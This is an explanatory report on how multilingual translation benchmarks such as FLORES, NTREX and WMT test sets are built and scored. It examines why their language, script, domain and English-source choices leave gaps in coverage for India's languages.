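# Representation gaps in multilingual AI benchmarks and the building of India-centric test sets

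## How multilingual test sets are built and scored

A multilingual benchmark is a fixed set of test items in many languages, with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare language systems with one another and to see how well one system handles different languages. Many benchmarks test translation, and most of these start with English sentences that the builders choose. The builders pay people to translate the sentences into every language on a list, then compare each system's output with the human translations. Their choice of sentences, languages and scoring formula therefore affects what anyone can learn from the scores about, say, a Hindi speaker's experience of a model.

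FLORES, a widely used translation benchmark, includes the English news sentence "Local media reports an airport fire vehicle rolled over while responding." *XTREME-UP* (2023), a benchmark for under-represented languages that reuses FLORES items, shows it next to a Xhosa translation. In a test of English-to-Hindi translation, this would be the source sentence, and English would be the source language because the sentence was first written in it. A professional translator might render it as *sthaniya media ke anusar, hawai adde ki ek damkal gadi mauke par jate samay palat gai* ("according to local media, an airport fire engine overturned while going to the scene"), which becomes the reference translation. A system then translates the same English sentence without access to the reference, and a formula compares the two Hindi versions to produce a numerical score. The system's English-to-Hindi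 result is its score over a thousand or more such sentences. If other translators put the same English sentences into Xhosa, Tamil and Lao, they create a parallel test set, which researchers can also use to test translation from Tamil to Lao.

### FLORES

*The FLORES Evaluation Datasets for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Guzmán, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first FLORES test sets, which paired English with Nepali and with Sinhala. Both are low-resource languages, meaning they have little digital text, translated data or annotated data, however many people speak them (Nepali has about 20 million speakers in Nepal alone). The team, mostly at Facebook, took sentences from Wikipedia articles in all three languages, so about half of each final test set came from text first written in Nepali or Sinhala. Two translators worked on each sentence separately. Software filtered out suspicious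 translations, such as those that mostly copied the source. Three raters scored the rest from 0 to 100, and the team rejected any translation that averaged below 70.

Guzmán and colleagues used Nepali and Sinhala articles because an earlier Asian test set drew only on English text. They warned that results on that set might not carry over to text originally written in the low-resource languages.

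For the next version, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) went back to English as the source language. In *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, they chose 3,001 English sentences from 842 articles and commissioned translations into 101 languages. A third of the sentences come from Wikinews (news reports), a third from Wikijunior (non-fiction for children) and a third from Wikivoyage (a travel guide). They used English because many Wikipedias have few well-structured articles and there are not enough translators to cover thousands of language pairs directly. Translating the same sentences into every language gave them 10,100 directions to test, including Xhosa to Zulu and Vietnamese to Thai, which earlier benchmarks had neglected.

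The drawback is translationese, the traces of translation that make a text differ from one first written in that language. Goyal and colleagues guessed that this would matter little, because systems for low-resource languages still made such severe mistakes that some stiffness in the test text would hardly show. The assumption was reasonable in 2021, but it becomes less so as systems stop making severe mistakes, because the stiffness of the references then accounts for more of the remaining difference between a system's output and the "right" answer.

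For each language in FLORES-101, a translation company translated all the sentences, and a second group of its translators edited the translations. Software then checked that the text was in the right language, had a plausible length, read fluently and wasn't copied from public translation engines. Copying was the biggest problem, even though the guidelines forbade it. A reference that repeats an engine's output gives that engine a near-perfect score, so if more than 10% of a language's sentences looked copied, the company had to translate again. A separate company then marked errors by type (mistranslation, unnatural wording, spelling and so on) and severity, and used the tally to calculate a quality score out of 100. A language needed a score of 90 to enter the benchmark. Of the 101 languages, 45 needed re-translation.

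FLORES-200 extended the same 3,001 sentences to 204 language varieties. It came out of *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's project to translate between 200 languages with a single model. Many of the added languages lack settled spelling or technical vocabulary, so translators and reviewers first agreed on script, spelling and borrowed words, did a trial of 200 sentences and compared results, then did the rest. Translators had to be native speakers with a minimum of two to five years' experience, depending on their degree. Reviewers typically had five years or more, though the project relaxed this rule for some languages because it could not find such people. Finally, reviewers graded a 20% sample, again against a threshold of 90. The work took up to 287 days per language.

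The 90% threshold is based on a tally of errors and does not mean that nine sentences in ten are right. For FLORES-200, the final check covered only one sentence in five. Outsiders cannot recompute the score. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) found no published definition, so they wrote their own, and most of the four languages they audited fell below the threshold.

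Volunteers maintain the current version, FLORES+. The Open Language Data Initiative, a community of researchers, takes in corrections and new languages through a yearly call at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task* (Burchell, Maillard and colleagues, 2024) reports ten accepted submissions, which together cover 16 languages across FLORES+ and a companion training set. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) reports eight more across several datasets and lists separate additions to FLORES+, including Bodo, Dogri, Konkani, Sindhi and Manipuri. The latest call (WMT, 2026) generally forbids contributors even to consult machine output. It also describes the usual workflow as starting from the original English sentences, so languages added this way bring no new subjects to FLORES+.

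### NTREX-128

Microsoft's *NTREX-128* (Federmann, Kocmi and Xin, 2022) follows the same plan with different text. Professional translators translated the English news test that WMT used in 2019, which has 123 documents and 1,997 sentences, into 128 target languages (the count includes some variants and alternative scripts). The translators had to be native speakers who were bilingual in English, and they were not allowed to produce references by correcting machine output.

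Bilingual raters from an independent company then scored every translated segment from 0 to 100 on how well it conveyed the meaning. Segments that scored below 50 went back to the translators for correction. This check covered more of the text than the FLORES-200 check but was less thorough. The raters saw every line, so they were less likely to miss a garbled sentence in an otherwise good file. But the threshold of 50 is low, and because the raters scored meaning more than fluency, an accurate translation in awkward Hindi would pass.

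Federmann and colleagues also advise against using NTREX to test translation into English. A Hindi-to-English test would give the system Hindi translated from an English news report rather than Hindi originally written for, say, a Lucknow newspaper. They scored translations in both directions with an automatic quality estimate, and the translated input scored higher than the authentic English for a sizeable subset of languages. FLORES, by contrast, promotes its coverage of all 10,100 directions as an advantage. That position seems fair for ranking weak systems in a pair like Xhosa and Zulu, which otherwise had no broad test, but Federmann and colleagues have the better case when the aim is to estimate how well a model handles what Hindi speakers actually write.

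### BLEU

BLEU, which dates from 2002, calculates the share of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference.

Suppose two systems translate the airport sentence. Output A is *sthaniya media ke anusar, hawai adde ka ek agnishaman vahan mauke par jate samay palat gaya*. It means the same as the reference but uses a more formal term for the fire engine. Output B is *sthaniya media ke anusar, hawai adde ki ek damkal gadi javab dete samay palat gai*. It uses the translator's word for the fire engine but translates "responding" literally, so the vehicle overturns while giving an answer.

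| Match with the reference | Output A (right meaning) | Output B (wrong meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 12 of 16 | 13 of 15 |
| Word pairs | 9 of 15 | 11 of 14 |
| Runs of three | 7 of 14 | 9 of 13 |
| Runs of four | 5 of 13 | 7 of 12 |
| Factor for short output | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| BLEU (out of 100) | 54 | 68 |

The mistranslation scores 14 points higher than output A, which loses points several times for one harmless synonym. Because *gadi* is feminine and *vahan* is masculine in Hindi, *ki* becomes *ka* and *gai* becomes *gaya*, and each change breaks more matches. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where some of these distortions cancel out. They are unlikely to cancel equally in every language, though, because a language with many word endings and agreement rules allows more correct translations that don't match the reference. This is one reason not to assume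 that the gap between a BLEU of 30 in Tamil and a BLEU of 40 in French reflects an equally large gap in quality.

BLEU also depends on how software splits text into words, and some languages, such as Burmese and Khmer, are written without spaces between words. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained one text splitter on all the FLORES-101 languages and called the resulting score spBLEU. spBLEU and ordinary BLEU ranked systems translating from English into Hindi almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99). For Tamil the correlation was only 0.41, so a developer choosing between Tamil systems could choose a different one depending on the splitter.

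### chrF++

The score chrF++ softens the word-matching problem by comparing sequences of characters. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, defines it with two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. Popović averages each over character sequences of length one to six plus single words and word pairs, and combines them as

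F = (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R), with b = 2.

With b = 2, a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.40 give F = (5 × 0.50 × 0.40) / (4 × 0.50 + 0.40) = 1.00 / 2.40, or about 0.42. Swapping the two values raises F to about 0.48 because b = 2 gives recall more weight, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something extra. Popović compared scores for b = 1, 2 and 3 against human ratings. On average, 2 and 3 matched the ratings equally well, and both did better than 1. Popović chose 2 partly because other researchers had found that tuning systems with b = 3 encouraged overlong sentences.

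Character matching helps most in languages that build words from many parts. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) gives the example of the Hausa word *littafi* ("book"), whose plural is *littattafai*. BLEU treats the two as unrelated words, while chrF++ gives credit for the letters they share. But the evidence for chrF++ is thinner than its wide use suggests. In Popović's tests, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.526 for word matching, 0.574 for character matching and 0.585 for the two combined, and the only target languages were English and Russian. chrF++ also still scores output B above output A, because B shares longer stretches of text with the reference.

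### COMET and other learned metrics

A learned metric is a model trained to predict human ratings. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) starts from XLM-RoBERTa, an existing model trained on text in 100 languages. XLM-RoBERTa turns the source sentence, the system's output and the reference into three lists of numbers that represent their meaning. In one version of COMET, a small network predicts a quality score from the lists for the output and the reference, along with the products and differences between the output's list and each of the other two. Training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and scores from human judgements. A metric of this kind could at least treat *agnishaman vahan* and *damkal gadi* as the same thing, and give a lower score to a translation in which a fire engine is "giving an answer" on the way to a fire.

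Rei and colleagues tested how often each metric ranked pairs of translations in the same order as human raters. For English into Gujarati, the only Indian target language in the comparison, BLEU scored 0.463, chrF 0.548 and the best COMET model 0.611, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. These scores mean the metrics matched the raters' order for about 73%, 77% and 81% of pairs.

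COMET's advantage depends on the underlying model having learned the language. That model, XLM-RoBERTa, was trained on text that included Hausa but not Fongbe, a West African language with 2.3 million speakers. Adjovi and colleagues scored four models from 2024 and 2025 in both languages. For Fongbe, COMET ranked the four in exactly the reverse of the BLEU and chrF++ order. It put Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with a BLEU score of 0.53 out of 100, first and Gemini 2.5 Flash last, although the native speakers who rated three of the systems preferred Gemini. For Hausa, COMET put Qwen last by a wide margin, as BLEU did.

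The Fongbe references in that experiment were poor. Adjovi and colleagues had taken them from a web-mined collection, and one of their examples was romanised Chinese. They also left Qwen out of the human ratings because its automatic scores were already so low. Bad references could explain low scores overall, but they are a weaker explanation for a complete reversal, and the contrast with Hausa points to the underlying model. Federmann and colleagues had already seen something similar in NTREX, where COMET scores looked broken for a subset of languages, possibly because COMET's training data had no examples in them.

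Adjovi and colleagues also found that system rankings based on fewer than 2,500 sentences could reverse with larger samples. Most researchers report results on the devtest portion of FLORES, which has 1,012 sentences. Clean references probably lower the number of sentences needed, but small gaps between systems on FLORES may still be unreliable.

Some researchers avoid unreliable COMET scores by testing only the languages COMET supports. *PAMT* (2026), a study that trains translation models by reinforcement learning, limited FLORES+ to languages that both its models and COMET support, which left 59 languages for its test on languages absent from its own training. This filter is sensible because an unreliable score is worse than none. But it can reduce a test set of more than 200 languages to a fraction of that number, and it excludes the languages with the least data.

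### Languages, subjects and settings

A benchmark can under-represent languages, subjects or cultural settings, and adding translations fixes only the language gap. That gap is the easiest to see, because readers can check which languages the benchmark lists. FLORES-200 left out many languages that are mainly spoken or have no written standard. The next section gives figures for how this and other choices affect India.

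A subject gap is a missing domain, meaning a subject area or type of text such as news, law or everyday conversation. If a test has no legal text, its Hindi score does not show whether a tenant can trust a translated eviction notice. A test that covers a subject can still have a gap in cultural setting if its sentences describe places, objects and habits from another culture. Sport, for example, is one of the ten topics in FLORES. Taguchi and colleagues asked a speaker of Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, to check the sentences, and the speaker knew of no accepted Jinghpaw term for a "pit stop" in motor racing or a "net point" in tennis. There was also no native word for "spring", because the region does not have four seasons.

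Jinghpaw nevertheless counts as a covered language. Its data consists of 3,001 sentences picked from English-language websites, which translators were asked to translate faithfully. The Hindi data was made the same way, and it includes the airport fire vehicle because the English data did. Goyal and colleagues did try to choose topics of general interest to readers of any language, and a news report about a road accident is hardly foreign to India. But nobody chose the sentences by asking what Hindi speakers write about or need translated. A model can do well on all of them and still fail on a ration card application or a message from a village council. *No Language Left Behind* acknowledges this problem in its own training set, which draws on English Wikipedia. It says the content reflects what the editors there find relevant and probably leaves out much from other cultures. Better translators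 cannot fix this, because the sentences are chosen before they start work.

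## Which languages the main test sets leave out

Language coverage is the share of languages in a group that a benchmark tests. It depends on the group chosen and on whether one counts languages, speakers, scripts or translation directions. For India, these measures give very different results.

### Counting India's languages

India's 2011 census, still the latest with results on language, identified 1,369 mother tongues. *IndicTrans2* (Gala, Chitale and colleagues, 2023) reports that 121 languages have at least 10,000 speakers and 31 have at least a million. The Eighth Schedule of the Constitution lists 22 "scheduled languages", which the government has a duty to develop. About 97% of Indians speak one of them as a first language. Gala and colleagues built a translation model, also called IndicTrans2, and a test set, IN22, that both cover all 22.

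FLORES-200 covers 19 of India's 22 scheduled languages. It leaves out Bodo, spoken mainly in Assam; Dogri, from the Jammu region; and Konkani, from Goa and the nearby coast. For NTREX, Gala and colleagues give the number as 16, 12 and 13 in different places. Federmann and colleagues list 12 scheduled languages in the NTREX paper: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. They describe a file in the data repository as more up to date, which might explain the 13. The 16 refers to "Indic" languages, so it may include some that are not scheduled.

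FLORES-200 omits Bodo, Dogri and Konkani, which make up 14% of the 22 scheduled languages but have only about 0.5% of their speakers. The census counted about 1.5 million first-language speakers of Bodo, 2.6 million of Dogri and 2.3 million of Konkani, or 6.3 million of the 1,171 million first-language speakers of scheduled languages. The ten scheduled languages missing from NTREX have 54 million speakers, including 15 million who speak Assamese and 14 million who speak Maithili.

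| What is counted | FLORES-200 | NTREX-128 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled languages | 19 of 22 (86%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| First-language speakers, in millions | 1,165 of 1,171 (99.5%) | 1,117 of 1,171 (95.4%) |
| Pairs of language and script | 20 of 25 (80%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Directions between scheduled languages | 342 of 462 (74%) | 132 of 462 (29%) |

(The 25 pairs are the ones IndicTrans2 supports, with Kashmiri, Manipuri and Sindhi in two scripts each. NTREX's 132 directions are nominal, because Federmann and colleagues recommend the set only for translation from English.)

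The speaker share is the right figure for estimating how many Indians a set of scores could apply to, but it barely changes when a small language is missing. Hindi alone makes up 45% of the total, while dropping Bodo would lower a benchmark's share by about a tenth of a percentage point. A public agency that has to publish in all 22 languages should count languages instead. Someone building a Tamil-to-Assamese translator needs the count of translation directions, which falls fastest because each missing language removes every pair it belongs to. FLORES-200 leaves out three of the 22 languages and loses 120 directions as a result.

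### Mother tongues counted as Hindi

The speaker figures also depend on how census officials group mother tongues. They count 528 million people as Hindi speakers, but only about 322 million of those named Hindi as their mother tongue. The other 206 million named others, such as Bhojpuri (51 million), Rajasthani (26 million), Chhattisgarhi (16 million) or Magahi (13 million). People have long disputed whether these are languages or dialects of Hindi. Gala and colleagues treat Bhojpuri as a language and rank it 26th in the world by number of native speakers.

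FLORES-200 covers more Indian languages than "19 of 22" suggests. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) lists every Indian language in the original release: the 19 scheduled ones; Bhojpuri, Chhattisgarhi, Magahi and Awadhi, which together have about 83 million speakers in the census; and Mizo, an unscheduled language of the northeast. Some 123 million other people in the census's "Hindi" total have a mother tongue with no FLORES-200 test set. They outnumber the speakers of Bodo, Dogri and Konkani by about nineteen to one. Many of them also speak Hindi, and some of the varieties they named are close to it, so not all of these varieties need a separate test, but a count based on the schedule doesn't show them at all.

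The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to whether it is listed in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution. Sanskrit is scheduled with about 25,000 first-language speakers, while Bhili, spoken in western India, has 10 million and is not. Ten unscheduled languages, including Bhili, have more than a million speakers each and about 25 million in total. FLORES-200 includes none of them.

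One experiment gives a rough idea of how well a Hindi score predicts results for related languages. Gala and colleagues had IndicTrans2 translate FLORES-200 sentences into English from four languages it did not officially support, labelling the input as Maithili. The model's chrF++ score was 67.5 for Hindi, compared with 67.4 for Magahi, 62.4 for Awadhi, 62.1 for Chhattisgarhi and 53.6 for Bhojpuri. The Hindi score was therefore close to the Magahi score but about 14 points too high for Bhojpuri. The largest model from *No Language Left Behind*, which supports all four languages, also did worst on Bhojpuri (58.5), so part of that drop may come from the test sentences. The experiment only tested translation into English, and a model that can understand Bhojpuri because it resembles Hindi or Maithili may still be unable to write it.

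### One language code, two varieties

A benchmark can also include a language but test a variety that some of its speakers don't use. Ali, Mateus and Mangue (2026) studied a case in Mozambique in *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation*. Xichangana, which about 1.8 million people speak there, shares a language code with South African Tsonga, and FLORES+ had only the Tsonga version. Ali and colleagues commissioned a Xichangana version from native speakers and scored the same system outputs against each version.

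Google Translate's output scored 22.4 spBLEU against the Tsonga references and 7.1 against the Xichangana ones. A smaller model from *No Language Left Behind* scored 18.9 and 5.8. The drops were smaller for Nyanja, which Mozambique shares with Malawi (where it is called Chichewa), at 6.1 and 3.0 points on matched sentences. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still showed a large gap when asked for each variety by name, scoring 21.4 for Tsonga and 7.5 for Xichangana.

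These drops probably overstate how much a Xichangana reader would fail to understand. Xichangana writes *sv* where Tsonga writes *sw*, so *sva* and *swa* count as different words, although a reader could easily connect them. Two translators working in the same variety would also choose many different words, and the comparison has no baseline for that disagreement. Still, the local references changed which system came first. Ali and colleagues trained a version of the smaller model on text in the Mozambican varieties. It scored 12.9 on Xichangana, well above Google, but scored below Google on Tsonga. Anyone choosing a system for Maputo from the Tsonga results would have chosen the wrong one, at least if local spelling and vocabulary matter to the users.

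An equivalent Indian test would score one Hindi output against both a Hindi and a Haryanvi reference. The Hindi reference may be the right one for a government notice, even in Haryana, because people there are used to reading official text in Hindi, but it is a much weaker choice for a voice assistant.

### Languages with two scripts

People write Sindhi in Arabic script or Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and Manipuri in Bengali script or its own Meitei script. FLORES-200 has Sindhi in Arabic script and Manipuri in Bengali script, while IN22 has Sindhi in Devanagari and Manipuri in Meitei script. Both benchmarks therefore include both languages, but FLORES-200 doesn't test whether a system can produce Manipuri text that readers of Meitei script can read. In a 2023 comparison by Gala and colleagues, the largest *No Language Left Behind* model had a score for Manipuri only in Bengali script,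 and Google Translate had a score for Sindhi only in Arabic script.

FLORES-200 includes the same Kashmiri sentences in both Arabic script and Devanagari, but translation scores for the two differ widely. When translating from English, IndicTrans2 scored 39.7 chrF++ in Arabic script and 19.2 in Devanagari, so an average would not reflect the quality that readers of either script get. IndicTrans2 had about 200,000 sentence pairs for Devanagari and 136,000 for Arabic script, so a shortage of training text is not the obvious explanation. However, the Devanagari pairs came almost entirely from automatic mining, while the newly commissioned human translations were all in Arabic script. The *No Language Left Behind* model showed nearly the same split (38.0 and 18.8), so poor mined data and inconsistent references are both plausible causes.

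The census records mother tongue but not script, so nobody can use it to convert these results into a share of speakers or to count the people who type Indian languages in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues say a large share of Indian users type this way, often mixing in English, as in Hinglish. FLORES-200 includes Hindi only in Devanagari.

### Test sentences without a reliable metric

Even when a test set includes the right variety and script, researchers need a way to score the output, and COMET is of little use for some languages besides Fongbe. Gala and colleagues reported COMET scores for only 13 of the 22 scheduled languages, the 12 in NTREX plus Assamese. The other nine have about 39 million first-language speakers. Gala and colleagues made chrF++ their main measure because it works in any language with a reference translation. That was sensible, but it leaves languages such as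 Santali and Bodo with only the cruder measure.

A metric supports a language if its model has seen text in that language, but to validate the metric for that language, researchers have to collect human ratings of translations and check that the metric agrees with them. In its 2026 call for open language data, WMT now asks for human ratings as well as translations, and cites IndicMT-Eval, a set of ratings for translation into five Indian languages, as a model. At most, the thirteen supported languages had a well-tested learned metric in 2023, and the real number was probably closer to five.

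### Additions to FLORES+

Most additions to FLORES+ come from small teams who translate the existing sentences into a language they know. For 2024, the *Papers* list kept by the Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI) includes Erzya (a Uralic language of Russia), Tuvan (a Turkic language of southern Siberia), Emakhuwa (from Mozambique), Karakalpak, Wu Chinese and Aragonese. For 2025, Dale and colleagues report two varieties of Ladin from northern Italy, Southern Uzbek, and Chuvash, Dargwa and Meadow Mari from Russia. OLDI gives the current total only as "over 200 languages".

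The Indian additions to FLORES+ are Bodo, Dogri, Konkani, Sindhi in Devanagari and Manipuri in Meitei script, all from the IndicTrans2 project. With these, FLORES+ has text in all 22 scheduled languages and all 25 pairs of language and script in the table above.

This coverage is more limited than it appears. Gala and colleagues describe extending the development set, the 997 sentences that developers use to tune a system, rather than devtest, which is usually used for published results. The Southern Uzbek addition was also a development set, translated by a single linguist. Gala and colleagues also used their new translations to choose between versions of IndicTrans2 during training, so any comparison on those translations would favor that model.

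Additions to test sets are also slow to reach other research. In November 2026, Arimbur and colleagues compared how many tokens different models need for the same sentence in 24 Indian languages. Tokens are the pieces into which a model splits text, and companies charge by the token. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Hindi needed 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Odia 5 times and Santali almost 14 times. The researchers have no figures for Bodo, Dogri or Konkani because they used the original FLORES-200, which lacks those languages. They also left out the conversational part of IN22, which covers all three, because downloading it required having an account and accepting its terms.

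Google's IndicGenBench (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is a larger effort of the same kind. It uses human translation to extend existing tests of translation, summarisation and question answering to a total of 29 languages of India and its neighbours. The translation part starts from FLORES and adds seven languages: Bodo, Konkani, Garhwali, Haryanvi, Malvi, Marwari and Rajasthani. The census groups the last five under Hindi, and together they have about 51 million speakers. Adding them covers far more people than completing the list of scheduled languages would. IndicGenBench omits Dogri, Kashmiri and Sindhi, so it also covers 19 of the 22 scheduled languages, but a different 19.

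Africa has similar gaps. The three sets by Ali and colleagues, for Xichangana, Mozambican Nyanja and Sena, raise the number of Mozambican languages in FLORES+ from one to four, about a fifth of the roughly twenty Bantu languages spoken there. FLORES+ now includes roughly the same share of India's 121 larger languages. Ali and colleagues also mention recent extensions to four minority languages of Nigeria (2025) and to Sudanese Arabic (2026). Yet *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of token costs, had to use a different dataset for Nigerian Pidgin, which tens of millions of people speak, because FLORES+ doesn't include it. As in India, the number of speakers alone doesn't determine which languages are included. A language tends to be added when a team with money, translators and an interest in it decides to do the work.

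All these extensions keep the original content. Ali and colleagues worked from the Portuguese version of FLORES because their translators knew Portuguese better than English, but that version is itself a translation of the English sentences. The Bodo and Sena data both include the sentence about the airport fire vehicle. Sharing the sentences makes scores comparable across languages. By contrast, linguists wrote the source texts for BOUQuET, a newer benchmark, in eight languages before translators extended the set to 275, according to *ALEE* (2026), a study that builds on it.

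## What the test sentences are about and where they come from

A benchmark can add fifty languages without covering any new subjects. It helps to separate three properties of a test sentence: its domain, the place it is about, and the language it was first written in. Problems with each need a different fix, though critics often group all three under the complaint that a test is "English-centric". Suppose an Indian state government wants to test a system on public-service text about India that officials wrote in Hindi. Each of the invented sentences below has one of the properties the government needs and lacks the other two.

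| Sentence | Public-service text | About India | First written in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring proof of address to the council office in Leeds by Friday. | Yes | No | No |
| Rain delayed the start of play at Eden Gardens in Kolkata. | No | Yes | No |
| *Yah Koriyai film thodi lambi hai, lekin ant achchha hai* ("This Korean film is a bit long, but the ending is good"). | No | No | Yes |

A test made of English cricket reports from Kolkata would be "about India" and still tell the government almost nothing about its own notices.

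### Topics and places in FLORES and NTREX

FLORES takes equal shares of its text from news, a travel guide and children's non-fiction, but its topics are much less balanced. Goyal and colleagues gave each sentence one of ten labels. Travel accounts for 1,529 of the 3,001 sentences (51%), politics for 341, science for 325, crime for 313 and sport for 162. Geography, entertainment, health, disasters and nature account for the remaining 331. Only 1,002 sentences come from the travel guide, so at least 527 "travel" sentences come from the news site or the children's books, which suggests the annotators used the label loosely. If the 67 health sentences are divided among the portions of FLORES in proportion to their size, devtest has about 23, too few to show how well a system translates medical advice.

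All of this is edited prose for a general reader. FLORES has no conversation domain and no label for public services, law, farming or religion. Some sentences probably touch on these subjects, since travel guides describe temples and crime reports mention courts. But a description of a temple for tourists uses different language from a notice to worshippers about festival timings, and translating trial reports does little to prepare a system for land records. NTREX is narrower still because it contains only news.

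Places are harder to count because neither team labelled sentences by country, but *CULTIVAR* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that 658 of the 997 sentences in the FLORES development set contain at least one named entity, such as a person, place or organisation. *Linear Cross-Lingual Mapping of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) discusses a few of the first ten FLORES sentences. One reports a protest on Whitehall, opposite the entrance to Downing Street. Another gives a price in US currency, which the Japanese translator changed to "about 1 yen".

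The outlets that published NTREX's source articles are a rough guide to what its sentences are about. NTREX uses the English source text of WMT's 2019 news test, and *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019) lists the outlet behind each of the 123 documents. British outlets supplied 53, including 18 from the BBC, and American outlets supplied 47 (if "ABC News" means the American broadcaster). The other 23 came from Reuters, Euronews, Russia Today and The Local. No Indian outlet is on the list. NTREX is therefore unlikely to have much on Indian state politics or the monsoon sowing season, though the list doesn't show where each story took place, and a BBC report can be about Bihar.

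### Translation direction

The source language matters most when researchers test a system in the opposite direction from the original translation. In a Hindi-to-English test on FLORES, the input is the translator's Hindi and the reference is the original English. That Hindi probably contains some translationese. WMT, for instance, told its translators in 2019 to be as literal as fluency allowed. Translationese makes the Hindi easier to translate into English, because the system is partly reversing the translator's work.

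The content is also wrong for the purpose. A Hindi writer might write *Tehsildar ne do bigha zameen ka patta radd kar diya* ("The tehsildar cancelled the lease on two bighas of land"). A good translation requires knowing that a tehsildar is a local revenue official and that a bigha is a unit of land whose size varies by region. It also requires judging whether an English reader needs either term explained. Hindi sentences about Whitehall don't test these abilities, a problem Chen and colleagues call a mismatch between language and content.

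Until 2019, half the input sentences in every WMT test were themselves translations. The organisers took 1,500 English sentences and 1,500 in the other language, translated each set, and used all 3,000 pairs in both directions. Barrault and colleagues warn that using translated input could distort both automatic and human evaluation. From 2019, almost all the WMT tests used only naturally written text as input.

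Federmann and colleagues advise against using NTREX in reverse because translated input scored higher for many languages when they compared the two directions. They scored the data with English as the source, then swapped the two sides and scored it again. They used COMET-src, a version of COMET that compares a translation with its source and needs no reference.

The experiment only weakly supports that advice. Federmann and colleagues describe it as quality estimation of the test data, so the scores seem to come from the human translations rather than from any system's output. Swapping the sides also puts natural English where the metric expects a translation. If the metric handles English better than, say, Lao, that alone could raise the score. They also found that scores were not comparable across language pairs, and they left further analysis for later. The advice still looks right, but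 the better reasons for it are that the input differs from what people write and is mostly about other places.

### Benchmarks that reuse FLORES sentences

FLORES is freely available in some 200 languages, which makes it easy to build other tests on. Belebele, a test of reading comprehension, has 900 multiple-choice questions on FLORES-200 passages in 122 languages. FLEURS is a dataset of text and speech in 102 languages, with recordings of people reading the sentences aloud. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) describes it as built on FLORES-101. SIB-200 tests whether a model can identify the topic of a sentence. Its builders labelled the English sentences of FLORES-200 and applied the same labels to the translations.

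A model's Hindi scores for translation, reading, speech recognition and topic classification can therefore all come from tests based on the same few thousand English sentences. Agreement among the four scores is weaker confirmation than it seems, because none of the tests includes a ration card application or a family argument.

The English origin of test sentences is easy to overlook when they are reused a second time. In *Multilingual European Language Models*, a survey of benchmarks for European languages, Barth and Rehm (2025) divide benchmarks into those translated from English benchmarks and those "not based on English data", and they put Belebele in the second group. Belebele isn't a translation of an earlier English benchmark, but its passages are translated from English text.

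### Naturally written text at WMT

To remedy this, WMT collected separate text in each language. The 2019 news test had text originally written in eight languages besides English. For Gujarati, the organisers used 70 documents, 67 from four Gujarati-language news outlets and three from the BBC. For testing a Gujarati-to-English system, this set is clearly a better choice than British and American news translated into Gujarati from NTREX, whose builders advise against using it this way.

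It is also expensive to repeat, because new text must be found and translated for each language. WMT relied on several sponsors: an EU project for Gujarati, Yandex for Kazakh and Russian, and Microsoft for Chinese and German. The Gujarati, Kazakh and Lithuanian tests were half the usual size, at about 1,000 sentences in each direction. NTREX reached 128 languages because Microsoft could send out the same English text for every translation.

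The larger drawback is that scores are hard to compare across languages. In the native tests for translation into English, the English references average 17.7 words per sentence for Gujarati, 20.4 for Kazakh and 26.0 for Lithuanian. If a system scores lower on Lithuanian than on Gujarati, the reason could be the language, the longer sentences or the subjects in the news at the time, and the score alone doesn't show which. A parallel test set removes the difference in subjects and most of the difference in sentence length. That is a good reason to accept translated text when testing whether a system serves Gujarati worse than Lithuanian, but not when testing how well it handles Gujarati news.

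WMT24++ is a parallel test set that extends WMT's 2024 test to 55 languages and dialects. It covers literary text, social media and transcribed speech as well as news, so it spans more domains than NTREX, and its text is more recent. But its source sentences are English, so its Hindi social media posts are translations of posts that English speakers wrote. *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter, and Vallader* (2025) adds six varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, in the same way. IN22, which has its own section below, also uses English as the source language, but its sentences are India-centric.

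### BOUQuET

BOUQuET, from Meta, is an attempt to have native text and a parallel test set at once. Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues (2025), in *BOUQuET*, had linguists write 250 sentences in each of eight languages: Egyptian Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The 2,000 sentences form short paragraphs in eight domains:

- how-to instructions
- conversations
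- fiction
- social media posts
- social media comments
- other web pages
- reflective pieces
- a miscellaneous group that includes disaster response and addresses to the nation

This adds the missing coverage of conversation, but farming, law and religion still have no domain of their own, and public services get at most a few miscellaneous sentences.

Texts from native sources aren't always about local subjects. The first Egyptian paragraph is a recipe for a well-known Egyptian dish, while the first Mandarin one explains how to set up a screen lock on a phone. Both are how-to texts that don't derive from English, but only the recipe is tied to a place.

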